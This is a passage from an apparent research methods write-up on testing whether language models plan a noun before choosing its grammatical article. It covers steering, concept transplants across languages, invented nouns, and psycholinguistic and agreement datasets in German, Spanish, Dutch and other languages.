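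### Synonyms with different genders

German has two everyday words for "car", the masculine "der Wagen" and the neuter "das Auto". A sofa is "die Couch" or "das Sofa", and a letter is "der Brief" or "das Schreiben".

If a model writes "das" in a prompt about a car, it may have already represented the noun "Auto", or it may only have linked the context to "das". To find out which, the experimenter has to make the model use a different noun with the same meaning, such as "der Wagen" instead of "das Auto". The prompt can ask for a word for a car, with its article, and give the word's first letter as "A" or "W". Alternatively, the experimenter can steer the model from "Auto" to "Wagen" before it writes the article.

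Steering a model from "das Auto" to "der Wagen", two German words for "car", changes the noun's gender but largely preserves the topic. If the article depends on the topic, as in the co-occurrence account, it should stay "das". It should also stay "das" if the model represents only the idea of a car and has not chosen a word for it. If the model represents the particular noun, we'd expect the article to switch to "der". When Maar and colleagues steered from "eye" to "heart", they changed the topic along with the noun, a problem that synonyms largely avoid.

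Steering between two words of the same gender, such as "die Orange" and "die Apfelsine" (both "orange"), should change the noun but not the article. Another check uses the dative case, where the neuter "Auto" and the masculine "Wagen" (both "car") take the same article, "dem". If steering towards "Wagen" makes "der" more likely after "mit" ("with"), where "der" is the feminine article, the vector is probably acting on the article directly.

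Synonyms are never perfect matches, though. "Wagen" is a little more formal than "Auto", and a model may have learned that formal texts about cars contain "der" more often. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. A Spanish programmer can be a "programador" or a "programadora", but "puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so an experimenter can't change its gender without using a different noun.

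It helps to include pairs in which the more formal word is neuter. The more formal word for a car is masculine, but the more formal word for a letter is the neuter "Schreiben". A model that had only learned a general link between formality and "der" would therefore choose the wrong article for letters. The model could still have learned a separate link for each topic, but each added pair makes this less plausible.

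### Invented nouns with a gender taught in the prompt

If a test uses invented nouns for things that don't exist, the model can't have learned in training which article goes with descriptions of those things. The prompt has to supply each noun's meaning and gender, and should do so in separate sentences.

| Purpose | German | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the meanings | Pralms schneiden Glas, Tosks polieren Holz. | Pralms cut glass, tosks polish wood. |
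| Teach the genders | Lena kommt mit der Pralm und holt den Tosk. | Lena comes with the pralm and fetches the tosk. |
| Test | Das richtige Werkzeug für Glas ist | The right tool for glass is |

The correct continuation is "die Pralm". German plurals don't show gender, so the first sentence doesn't reveal that the tool for glass is feminine. The second sentence shows the genders through the feminine dative "der" and the masculine accusative "den", but it doesn't mention glass, so only the noun "Pralm" connects glass with the feminine gender.

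A model that relied on associations from training would have to fall back on a common article. A model that copied the article from the prompt would write "der Pralm". To write "die Pralm", a model has to connect glass with the right noun, infer that noun's gender and put the article in the nominative.

The plural ending here is "-s" because many feminine nouns have plurals in "-en", which could reveal the gender. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) notes that some linguists consider "-s" the default for new nouns, although "-en" is the most frequent ending. A word's shape can also suggest a gender. For that study, a German speaker supplied an article for each of 200 invented nouns. "Pralm" should therefore be feminine in half of the prompts and masculine in the other half. This also controls for a general preference for the masculine, which Sukumaran and colleagues found in both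 their French models and their French speakers.

In Spanish, a prompt can indicate the gender of a made-up noun without including an article for the model to copy. "Su" ("her") is the same for both genders, so in "su trel roja" ("her red trel") only the adjective shows that "trel" is feminine. The model should then write "la trel". Sukumaran and colleagues did something similar in French. They used "l'", which is the same for both genders before a vowel, so only "noir" or "noire" ("black") showed the noun's gender. But they tested agreement after the noun had already appeared in the text.

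The model could still choose the right article without lookahead if it combines the facts while it reads. When it reaches "Pralm" in the second sentence, it can fetch the information about glass from the first sentence and store that the tool for glass is feminine. It could later retrieve this gender without representing "Pralm". To check, the experimenter can teach the model two feminine nouns, decode from the hidden state at "ist" which of them is coming, and test whether removing that noun's representation affects the article.

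As in Kim and Lee's translations with invented tokens, the model only has to retrieve a noun that is already in the prompt.

### A long modifier between article and noun

German can put a phrase between an article and its noun. In "die von den Römern vor fast zweitausend Jahren gebaute Brücke" ("the bridge built by the Romans almost two thousand years ago"), eight words separate "die" from "Brücke". The participle "gebaute" ("built") would have the same ending before a masculine or neuter noun, so none of the eight words repeats the gender marked by "die".

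With modifiers of different lengths, an experimenter can measure how far ahead the model represents the noun:

| Words between | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | die Brücke |
| 1 | die alte Brücke |
| 4 | die von den Römern gebaute Brücke |
| 8 | die von den Römern vor fast zweitausend Jahren gebaute Brücke |

The prompt has to make these modifiers predictable before the article appears, for example with captions that all use the same one, such as "der von den Römern gebaute Turm" (tower) and "das von den Römern gebaute Theater". Inserting the modifier after the article would not work, because the model's probability for "die" depends only on the text before it.

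The experimenter then changes the planned noun from "Brücke" to "Theater" just before the article and measures how much probability moves from "die" to "das". If the model links the description directly to the article, the change should have no effect at any length. If the model looks only a word or two ahead, the effect should appear in the top rows and fade further down. If the model has committed to the noun, the effect may persist over all eight words.

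A probe can test whether the noun is decodable at each word of the modifier. The article has already ruled out nouns of other genders, so the probe should have to distinguish nouns of the same gender, such as "Brücke" and "Mauer" ("wall"). If the noun is decodable before "die", but not during the part about the Romans, and then becomes decodable again at "gebaute", this would suggest, though not prove, that the model recomputed it.

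A weaker effect at eight words could also mean that such phrases are unfamiliar to the model. To test this, the experimenter can express the same content with a relative clause, as in "die Brücke, die die Römer vor fast zweitausend Jahren gebaut haben". The phrase is just as long, but the article stands next to its noun.

### Adjectives in English and German

In English, an adjective inserted between the article and the noun determines whether the article is "a" or "an". In "an old bridge", for example, the map that Kim and Lee trained has to predict "old" rather than "bridge".

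With the right words, the same phrases can test both kinds of lookahead:

| Planned phrase | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| ripe apple | a ripe apple | der reife Apfel |
| ripe pear | a ripe pear | die reife Birne |
| unripe apple | an unripe apple | der unreife Apfel |
| unripe pear | an unripe pear | die unreife Birne |

Changing the planned noun from "apple" to "pear" should change the German article but not the English one. Changing the adjective from "ripe" to "unripe" should change only the English article, from "a" to "an". An intervention that disrupted articles in general would not produce this pattern, and neither would a model that always based the article on the noun.

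The English results need careful interpretation because the model may skip the adjective. If it omits "ripe" 10% of the time, "an" should have a probability of 0.1 when the planned noun is "apple" and close to zero when it is "pear", even if the model only looks one word ahead. A larger difference would mean that the noun influences an article it shouldn't control, much as "elephant" slowed people down when they said "a purple elephant".

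If the prompts for ripe and unripe fruit differ enough, a direct link from context to article could still produce the right forms in all eight cells. As with the other designs, the evidence for lookahead comes from the intervention. The adjective should also go equally well with both nouns, since a model may have stored a fixed phrase like "chartered accountant" as one unit.

### Swedish articles and endings

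A model may write the wrong article because it hasn't learned the noun's gender, or because it has learned the gender but fails to use it before writing the article. Swedish can separate these explanations. Its indefinite article comes before the noun, as in "en bil" ("a car") and "ett hus" ("a house"), but "the" is an ending, as in "bilen" ("the car") and "huset" ("the house"). Gender determines both forms, but only the indefinite article requires the model to look ahead.

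The experimenter describes a house and asks for the word once with "a" and once with "the". The possible results are:

| What the model can do | "ett" before "hus" | "-et" after "hus" |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't know the gender | often wrong | often wrong |
| knows the gender but doesn't look ahead | often wrong | right |
| knows the gender and looks ahead | right | right |
| knows the gender and links this context to "ett" | right | right |

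If a model got 98% of the endings right but only 60% of the articles (invented figures), ignorance of gender could explain very little of the gap. But the last two rows are identical, so the Swedish comparison is better for explaining a model's failures than its successes. To tell those rows apart, the experimenter can remove the noun's representation before the phrase begins and then force the model to continue with the intended noun. If the model had used the noun to choose the article, "ett" should become less likely. The model should still get the ending right, because "hus" is already in the text by then.

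Several details could spoil the comparison. If "huset" is a single token, the model chooses the noun and its ending together, so the test needs nouns whose ending is a separate token. "Husen" also means "the houses", so the prompt has to make clear that there is only one house. Adjectives are best avoided because they add an article before the noun that also depends on gender, as in "det stora huset" ("the big house").

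### A baseline that never learns the nouns

To estimate how well a model could choose articles from the context alone, an experimenter can train a second, smaller model on many contexts and the articles that follow them, with the nouns after the articles deleted. The smaller model can learn that texts about rivers often continue with "die" without learning that "Brücke" follows.

The surrounding text can reveal much about a noun's gender. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a test of a model's ability to identify the gender of Latin and Occitan nouns. The model's F1 score was 0.665 when given only the noun, 0.902 when given the sentence with the noun hidden, and 0.929 when given both. But the model could use the words on both sides of the hidden noun, which probably included some that agreed with it. A baseline for lookahead should use only the words before the article.

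Even those can contain clues. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) found that a noun's gender correlates with the adjectives that describe it in Wikipedia text in German, Spanish and three other languages. Neutral sentences reduce such clues. Xiao and Li, for instance, put each noun into short templates that merely mention or describe it. However, a sentence that fits any noun gives a model no reason to expect a particular one, so it can't test lookahead.

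Let $P$ be the probability that the large model gives to the correct article $a_i$ in context $c_i$, and $Q$ the baseline's probability. The average advantage over $N$ examples is

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(a_i\mid c_i)}{Q(a_i\mid c_i)}$$

If $P$ is 0.8 and $Q$ is 0.5 throughout, $A$ is about 0.68 bits. This advantage doesn't measure lookahead, because the large model may have learned better direct links from far more training text. An advantage of zero wouldn't rule out lookahead either, since the context may predict the article equally well with or without a noun in between.

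The baseline is more useful for choosing test sentences. When it confidently picks the wrong article and the large model picks the right one, a simple association is less likely to explain the large model's choice. Those sentences are the best places to intervene on the noun.

### Moving concepts between languages

Another way to vary the gender is to keep the concept and change the language. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German ("die Brücke") and masculine in Spanish ("el puente"), while the word for "tower" is masculine in German ("der Turm") and feminine in Spanish ("la torre").

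A model that writes the correct German and Spanish articles for both "bridge" and "tower" can't be storing one gender with each concept, because each noun's gender differs between the two languages. But it could have learned separately that German texts about bridges contain "die" and that Spanish ones contain "el". The design becomes informative about lookahead when an experimenter replaces the model's representation of a bridge with that of a tower in both languages.

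Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, developed a method for this kind of transplant. They prompted Llama 2 7B with five examples of translated words, followed by a word to translate. They then copied hidden states from one such prompt into another with a different word and different languages.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model a prompt asking for "lemon" in Chinese and replaced the hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time, with the state from a prompt asking for "book" in Italian. When they replaced it in any of the first 12 of the 32 layers, the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". In the next few layers, the replacement made it write "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and from about halfway through the model, "libro", the Italian for "book". So the output language and the concept enter the last position at different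 layers, and a late transplant there carries over both.

To move the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the word to be translated, at one layer and every layer above it. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "book". Inserting the average of the states from five prompts in different languages worked better, which suggests that much of the representation is not specific to any one language. They found the same improvement in the other models they tested, including Llama 2 70B.

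*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the transplants at 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. It used 256 pairs of concepts and counted a transplant as successful only if the model wrote the whole word correctly. For most language pairs, the model wrote the word for the inserted concept about as accurately as in normal translation, or more accurately. This ability appeared early in training.

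Some of the improvement came from changes in how the model interpreted a word. Without a transplant, it sometimes copied the French "coin" ("corner") into English unchanged, or translated "femme" as "woman" where the answer key had "wife". A shift in meaning could also change a German article, since "der See" is a lake and "die See" is the sea. A test of articles should avoid nouns whose gender depends on their meaning.

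These experiments don't show whether a transplanted concept changes the article, because the prompts elicited bare nouns. Körner and colleagues used English, Russian and Chinese as output languages, and Russian and Chinese have no articles. *RomanLens* (2025) applied the method to Hindi, which has grammatical gender but no definite article. Dumas and colleagues also had the model write definitions of transplanted concepts, some in French, but scored the definitions only on similarity of meaning.

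The closest result comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who swapped noun features between Chinese sentences and found that the classifier often changed to suit the new noun. The swap was within one language, so it could not contrast one language's gender with another's.

### A worked experiment with bridges and towers

The method can also test articles if the example translations in the prompt include them, such as "das Buch" or "el libro" for Finnish "kirja" ("book"). The last line gives Finnish "silta" ("bridge") without a translation, and the model should write "die Brücke" in the German version and "el puente" in the Spanish one. Finnish has neither articles nor grammatical gender, so "silta" doesn't reveal which article to use.

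The inserted representation should also come from languages without gender. Brinkmann and colleagues found gender features that many languages share, so a representation of "tower" taken from a German prompt might carry a "masculine" feature and push the Spanish article towards "el". Removing gender afterwards may not be reliable, because Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, found that methods for removing gender don't transfer easily between languages, although classifiers for gender do. Averaging the hidden states for "tower" over translations between languages such as Turkish, Hungarian and Japanese is safer.

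The experimenter inserts this average at "silta" and records the probability of each article. Other concepts serve as comparisons, because they should change only one of the articles or neither. All the probabilities in this table are invented, and the German ones leave some probability for "das".

| Inserted concept | German noun | der | die | Spanish noun | el | la |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
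| none (bridge) | die Brücke | 0.06 | 0.90 | el puente | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| clock | die Uhr | 0.08 | 0.86 | el reloj | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| tree | der Baum | 0.69 | 0.23 | el árbol | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| door | die Tür | 0.07 | 0.88 | la puerta | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| tower | der Turm | 0.70 | 0.22 | la torre | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| random vector | | 0.07 | 0.87 | | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The clock has the same genders as the bridge, so it shows how much the articles move when an unrelated concept replaces the original. Subtracting this from the effect of the tower gives, for German,

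$$E=\log_2\frac{P(\text{der}\mid\text{tower})}{P(\text{die}\mid\text{tower})}-\log_2\frac{P(\text{der}\mid\text{clock})}{P(\text{die}\mid\text{clock})}$$

With the invented numbers, $E$ is 1.67 − (−3.43), or about 5.1 bits. The same calculation with "la" and "el" gives about 4.8 bits for Spanish.

The result is useful because it combines two languages. If the tower carried a masculine feature shared across both, "der" would become more likely in German, but "la" would not in Spanish. If the transplant merely disrupted the model's processing, transplanting the clock should disturb the articles as much as transplanting the tower does. And if the articles depended only on the rest of the prompt, none of the transplanted concepts should change them.

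The model should also continue past the article, because the noun could change without the article changing. "Die Turm" would mean that the inserted concept changed the noun but not the article. "Der Brücke" would suggest that the transplant affected the article by some other route. It is best to compare each article with the one the model normally writes for the inserted concept, and separately with the correct one, as Hanna and Ameisen did for classifiers. Otherwise, the transplant would seem to fail in a model that wrongly treats "Turm" as feminine.

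A real experiment would need many sets of concepts, chosen with some care:

- The nouns should be about equally frequent in each language, because a model may retrieve a common noun more easily. Walls are unsuitable, since Spanish has both "el muro" and "la pared".
- Each article should be the starting point equally often, in the examples as well as the tests. Otherwise a general drift towards "der" or "la" could look like success. The examples should all be singular, because "die" is also the German plural article.
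- The articles should be single tokens after the opening quotation mark. If "silta" is split into several tokens, replacing only the last may leave part of the bridge in place. The nouns should not begin with the same token, and the experimenter should score whole words. Körner and colleagues give the example of "organ" and "organizer", which may look identical at the first token.
- The random vectors should be as far from the original hidden state as the real transplants are. The experimenter can also measure the effect on grammar that shouldn't change, as Boguraev and colleagues did when they tested their directions for one grammatical pattern on others.

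Even the ideal result would not rule out one form of the co-occurrence account. The model might link the concept of a tower directly to "der" when it writes German and to "la" when it writes Spanish, without using "Turm" or "torre". The article would then be associated with an abstract concept instead of a description.

Synonyms of different genders, such as "das Auto" and "der Wagen", can test whether the planned noun determines the article. The experimenter inserts the concept of a car into the German prompt and then, at the opening quotation mark, steers the model from "Auto" to "Wagen". If the concept is linked directly to the article, the article shouldn't change, because the concept is still a car. If "das" becomes "der", and the same steering doesn't raise the probability of "der" after "mit", where both nouns take "dem", the noun is the more likely cause.

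The translation prompt gives the model the concept directly, in the Finnish word "silta". A harder version would replace that word with a description of something that carries a road across a river, so the model must infer that the noun is "bridge" before choosing the article. The concept may then be spread over several words, and replacing the hidden states at only one of them could fail even if the model plans the noun.

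## Which existing datasets can be used

An experimenter can quickly write a few translation prompts about bridges and towers, but a test on ordinary sentences needs many contexts that each lead a reader to expect a particular noun. Psychologists have written such contexts for twenty years, so it makes sense to start with theirs.

A suitable dataset would meet four requirements. The trigger must come after the agreeing form, and there must be measurements of how strongly people expect the trigger. Each form must be correct about equally often, so that a model can't succeed by defaulting to "a" or "der". The experimenter must also be able to control for direct associations between contexts and articles, for example with two contexts that share most of their words but need different articles. No public dataset seems to meet all four requirements without changes.

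### English sentences with "a" and "an"

Among existing datasets for English, the sentences that DeLong and colleagues wrote in 2005 come closest to what is needed. Nieuwland and colleagues published a lightly edited version of the full list as a supplement to their nine-laboratory replication, which appeared in eLife under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY). The raw sentence completions are on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a site where researchers share materials.

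Each of the 80 contexts has two endings, such as "a kite" and "an airplane". Each combination of article and noun is the more expected ending in one context and the less expected ending in another. If every context pairs an "a" with an "an", then "an" is the more expected article in 40 of the 80, a far better balance than in ordinary text.

People supplied the nouns in the norms after reading a fragment that already contained the article, so the 89% for "kite" is its probability after "a". A test of lookahead needs the probability before the article, which is the probability of "a" (0.86) times 0.89, or about 77%. In many other contexts, the noun is much less predictable.

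To test a model that generates text, the experimenter cuts each sentence before the article and compares the probabilities of "a" and "an". An adjective before the noun can still change which article is correct, so it is worth sampling some continuations to see how often the model adds an adjective.

The set does little to control for word associations. "Fly a" is a common phrase, so a model could choose "a" from "fly" alone. A matched context would keep the last words but change the expected noun, as in "The day was clear so the pilot went outside to fly", which suggests "an airplane". Somebody would have to write and check a matched context for each one in the set.

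### Spanish and Dutch sentences

The Spanish experiments by Wicha and colleagues date from 2003 and 2004, and their sentences and norms do not seem to be public. An experimenter could request them, as Nieuwland did for the English set. Otherwise, the experimenter could use the Spanish descriptions that Hanna and Ameisen wrote for models, which already put the noun last but have no human norms.

Dutch materials are easier to get. *Definitely saw it coming?* (Fleur, Flecken and colleagues, 2020) used short stories followed by "de" or "het", and all its materials are on OSF. Only the stories that lead people to expect a definite article are directly usable, because in the others a model would normally write "een" ("a"), which is the same for both genders.

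*Anticipating words during spoken discourse comprehension* (Nieuwland, Arkhipova and Rodríguez-Gómez, 2020) repeated the Dutch experiment on adjective endings with 187 listeners and twice as many stories as the original. Its materials are also on OSF. The experimenter would have to supply "een" and compare two forms of one adjective, such as "groot" and "grote" ("big"). The experimenter therefore chooses the adjective, but its form still depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

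Another Dutch source is useful mainly for its nouns. *A behavioural dataset for studying individual differences in language skills* includes a test with 84 nouns for common objects, of which 42 take "de" and 42 take "het". The test sentences go with pictures, which a text model can't see, and describing the pictures in the prompt would give away the nouns. But an experimenter could start with this balanced set of nouns and write a new description for each.

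The German experiments in Lorette's *The use of lexico-semantics and gender marking as cues to prediction* have the same problem. Listeners looked at pictures while they heard a verb, a gendered article or both.

### German sentences with two measured completions

The German set by Haeuser and Borovsky is probably the best candidate for conversion. It has 48 sentence beginnings (called "frames"). In one, Anne is afraid of spiders and doesn't like going down into "den Keller" ("the basement", masculine), which is the expected ending. The unexpected ending is "das Schlafzimmer" ("the bedroom", neuter). The paper is under CC BY, and the sentences are on OSF.

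Forty students completed each frame, which stopped before the article, so these norms don't have the problem that affects the English nouns. On average, 81% gave the expected article and 78% the expected noun. The students could also give a second completion, which is rare in such norms. This identifies another noun that fits the same context, so an experimenter can steer a model from one noun to the other without changing the topic much.

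Haeuser and Borovsky could use only 32 frames to compare the two completions. They dropped some frames in which both completions meant nearly the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". The dropped frames may be among the most useful for a test of lookahead, since the German words are probably "das Gras" and "der Rasen", which differ in gender.

The case of the noun phrase also matters. In another frame, Paul has just got his driving licence and is always driving around with "dem Auto" ("the car"). This frame needs the dative, so it can only separate feminine nouns from masculine and neuter ones. In 19 frames the unexpected article is "die", which could introduce a plural of any gender. Haeuser and Borovsky don't report how many expected nouns belong to each gender, so the experimenter has to count them and perhaps write more frames.

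Two other German sources could supply those. The sentences by Nicenboim and colleagues are all in the accusative, which avoids the problem with the dative. *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* (Sterner, Stadler and Knolle, 2026) provides completion norms for 619 sentences that weren't designed to test articles. Where the missing word is a noun after a gendered article, an experimenter could remove the article too and collect new norms.

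### Published sentences in the training data

Any of these sentences may be in a model's training data. This is most likely for the kite example, because the 2005 paper had been cited 766 times by the time of the replication, and many of the citing papers probably quote the sentence. A model that memorized "to fly a kite" from them could produce the phrase without planning ahead.

Memorisation is less of a worry for the complete lists than for the famous examples. The lists contain both endings, so memorising them wouldn't by itself favour the expected one. The risk is greater for benchmarks that mark one sentence as correct, such as the Japanese benchmark *JBLiMP*, which someone has posted on Hugging Face as plain text.

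For models with public training text, such as OLMo 2, an experimenter can search that text for the test sentences and remove any that appear from the test set. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, includes a similar step. For other models, the experimenter can rewrite each context with new names and details. A large drop in accuracy would suggest memorisation, if the model still predicts the same noun. Rewriting makes the human norms less exact, but the model's own predictions matter more here.

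### Multilingual agreement benchmarks

Agreement benchmarks are much larger and cover many more languages. Most consist of *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy walks" and "The boy walk". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages and is available under CC BY. The pairs cover agreement in number, person and gender between subjects and verbs or participles. Each pair consists of a sentence from an existing collection and a copy in which a program replaced the verb or participle with a form that doesn't agree.

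In many of these pairs, the verb comes before its subject. The Dutch sentence "Daar moest wel een flinke prijs tegenover staan" ("There had to be a hefty price in return") needs the singular "moest" because of "prijs" ("price"), four words later. Jumelet and colleagues don't give the total number of pairs in this order, but they report how many languages have at least ten such pairs for each kind of agreement. Together, those figures imply at least 4,750 such pairs across 90 languages, just under 4% of the benchmark. The real number is probably a good deal higher.

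When a verb comes before its subject, its form doesn't necessarily depend on that subject. Arabic verbs, for example, stay singular before a plural subject. In 66 of the 90 languages, a statistical test confirmed that the form before the subject has to match it in at least one kind of agreement.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Jumelet and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole sentences because this gives one measure for both word orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Daar" a model gives the wrong plural "moesten" a probability of 0.04 and the correct "moest" 0.02. The rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.01 after "moest" and 0.0001 after "moesten". The correct sentence then scores higher, at 0.0002 against 0.000004, although the wrong verb was twice as probable as the correct one. As in the study of Japanese word order, the preference for the correct sentence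 comes entirely from the later words.

An experimenter can fix this by comparing only the two verbs, but "Daar" gives a model no reason to expect a price, so the sentence would also need earlier text that makes the noun likely. The two best multilingual models reached an average accuracy of 90.2%, but for this reason their results are not evidence of lookahead, even on the pairs with the verb first. In slides from February 2026, Jumelet names word order as the topic of version 2.0.

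*Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLAMS, a smaller benchmark covering English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian. It has seven constructions, with sentences such as "The farmer near the parents smiles". The subject comes before the verb in all seven, so no item can test lookahead. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) rebuilt the benchmark with controlled word frequencies but kept the subject before the verb.

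Like the Swedish endings, CLAMS can still test which agreement rules a model has learned. The grammar program used to build it is also public, and an experimenter could generate sentences with it in which the trigger comes later.

*JBLiMP* (Someya and Oseki, 2023) contains 331 Japanese sentence pairs from linguistics articles, covering 11 phenomena. The largest group, with 140 pairs, concerns the order of phrases and their case markers. One pair contrasts "Taroo-ga Hanako-ni au" ("Taroo meets Hanako") with the same sentence using "o" instead of "ni". The final verb "au" requires "ni", so the trigger comes after the case marker. Not all 140 pairs work this way, and someone would have to count the ones that do by hand. In the 61 pairs on verbal agreement, such as those with honorific verbs, the subject comes before the verb.

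Fifteen native speakers judged each pair, and Someya and Oseki removed 36 pairs on which the majority disagreed with the linguists. But nobody measured how strongly people expect the verb. "Taroo-ga Hanako" gives no reason to expect "meet" rather than "call", which takes "o". *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) kept the group with case markers because earlier models scored at least 85% on it. That score has the same weakness as the Dutch example.

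Other benchmarks contain a few suitable constructions. The English *BLiMP* (2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and some pairs keep the noun and change the word before it, as in "this book" and "these book". Two Chinese benchmarks, CLiMP and SLING, include classifiers, which come before their nouns. For German, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) used DistilLingEval, which has 82,711 samples on eight phenomena. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) lists further benchmarks, including ones for Turkish and Irish. All of these benchmarks would need new contexts and a score for the agreeing form alone.

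### Reading corpora and treebanks

Reading corpora record how long people spend on each word of a text. The Potsdam Sentence Corpus has eye movements for 144 German sentences and the predictability of each word. The MECO project covers reading in 13 languages, including German, Dutch and Spanish, and BCCWJ-EyeTrack covers the reading of Japanese newspaper text.

These corpora can show whether a model's expectations resemble those of readers. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* found that reading time increases with surprisal even among very unlikely words, so the comparison suggested earlier for the N400 would also work with reading times on articles. Those data will be sparse because readers often skip articles. In Japanese, readers have already seen the case marker when they reach the final verb, so their reading time on the verb reflects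 what they inferred from the marker. Neither result would show how a model chooses the article or case marker.

Reading experiments can also supply carefully matched sentences. In *The effect of decay and lexical uncertainty on processing long-distance dependencies*, German readers had to wait several words for the second part of a split verb. The sentences in each set differed only in the verb. But no agreeing form in these sentences depends on the second part, so they could test forward planning but not backward planning.

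*Treebanks* are collections of sentences with grammatical labels, including links between each word and the word it depends on. A short program can use these links to find every German article whose noun comes at least two words later, or every dative object whose verb comes at the end of the clause. Universal Dependencies, the source of MultiBLiMP's sentences, had 296 treebanks for 168 languages in version 2.15, and their licences differ.

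Such a search would show how often real texts need a long lookahead. It would also supply natural modifiers for phrases like "die von den Römern gebaute Brücke" ("the bridge built by the Romans"). The search depends on accurate labels, however, and Jumelet and colleagues left out one German treebank, HDT, because of its annotation quality.

Few ordinary sentences make one noun very likely, and treebanks have no completion norms to identify those that do. It would be best to run a model on thousands of contexts extracted from treebanks and keep those in which it assigns one noun a high probability. The experimenter can then look for pairs of contexts that have similar wording but whose likely nouns differ in gender.

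### Comparison of the datasets

| Dataset | Size | Trigger after the form? | Expectations measured? | Forms balanced? | Associations controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English a / an (Nieuwland and colleagues) | 80 contexts, two endings each | yes | yes, but nouns only after the article | yes | no |
| Spanish articles (Wicha and colleagues) | no public file | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| Dutch de / het (Fleur and colleagues) | short stories on OSF | yes | yes | needs checking | partly |
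| German articles (Haeuser and Borovsky) | 48 frames | yes | yes, with second completions | needs checking | partly, through the second noun |
| MultiBLiMP (Jumelet and colleagues) | 128,321 pairs, 101 languages | in at least 4,750 pairs | no | roughly | no |
| CLAMS (Mueller and colleagues) | seven constructions, five languages | never | no | yes | not relevant |
| JBLiMP (Someya and Oseki) | 331 pairs | in some of 140 pairs | no | no | no |
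| Potsdam Sentence Corpus | 144 sentences | in some sentences | yes | no | no |
| Universal Dependencies | 296 treebanks | in many sentences | no | by selection | by selection |

### Turning the German frames into a test

1. Cut each of the 48 frames just before the article and discard the rest. For the basement sentence, the prompt ends in "nach unten in" ("down into"). Rewrite the names and details in case the model has read the original.

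2. Sort the frames by case. Use those in the accusative or nominative to compare all three genders. In the dative, compare only feminine nouns with the others.

3. Find out which noun the model expects by asking it to complete the frame with a single noun and no article. Keep the frames in which one singular noun has a probability of at least 0.7, whether or not people chose the same noun. It would be a mistake to use free continuations for this. A model that writes "den Keller" 70% of the time must already give "den" a probability of at least 0.7, so the filter would guarantee the right article.

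4. Score whole nouns, not their first tokens. A German compound takes the gender of its last part, so "Wasserflasche" ("water bottle") is feminine although "Wasser" is neuter. Lorenz and Beyersmann (2026), in *Head-driven gender assignment in noun-noun compound recognition*, found that only the article of the last part helped people recognise such words.

5. Count the expected nouns of each gender and write new frames until the numbers are equal. With only 20 frames and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, so more frames are worth the effort.

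6. Predict the share of each article from the nouns. If $c'$ is the prompt that asks for a bare noun and $N_g$ is the set of nouns with gender $g$, the prediction is
$$\hat P(g)=\sum_{n\in N_g}P(n\mid c')$$
Suppose the model gives "Keller" 0.80, the feminine "Garage" 0.15 and the neuter "Untergeschoss" ("basement floor") 0.05. The shares of "den", "die" and "das" in the original frame should then be close to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A poor match suggests that the model isn't using these nouns to choose the article. A good match is also possible under the co-occurrence account, so the test can't stop here.

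7. Train the baseline that never learns the nouns, and mark the frames where it picks the wrong article.

8. In those frames first, steer the model from its expected noun to the second completion before it writes the article. As with the synonyms, the article should change only if the two nouns differ in gender, which "Milch" ("milk") and "Sahne" ("cream") do not. Let the model finish the phrase each time, and record the article and the noun separately.
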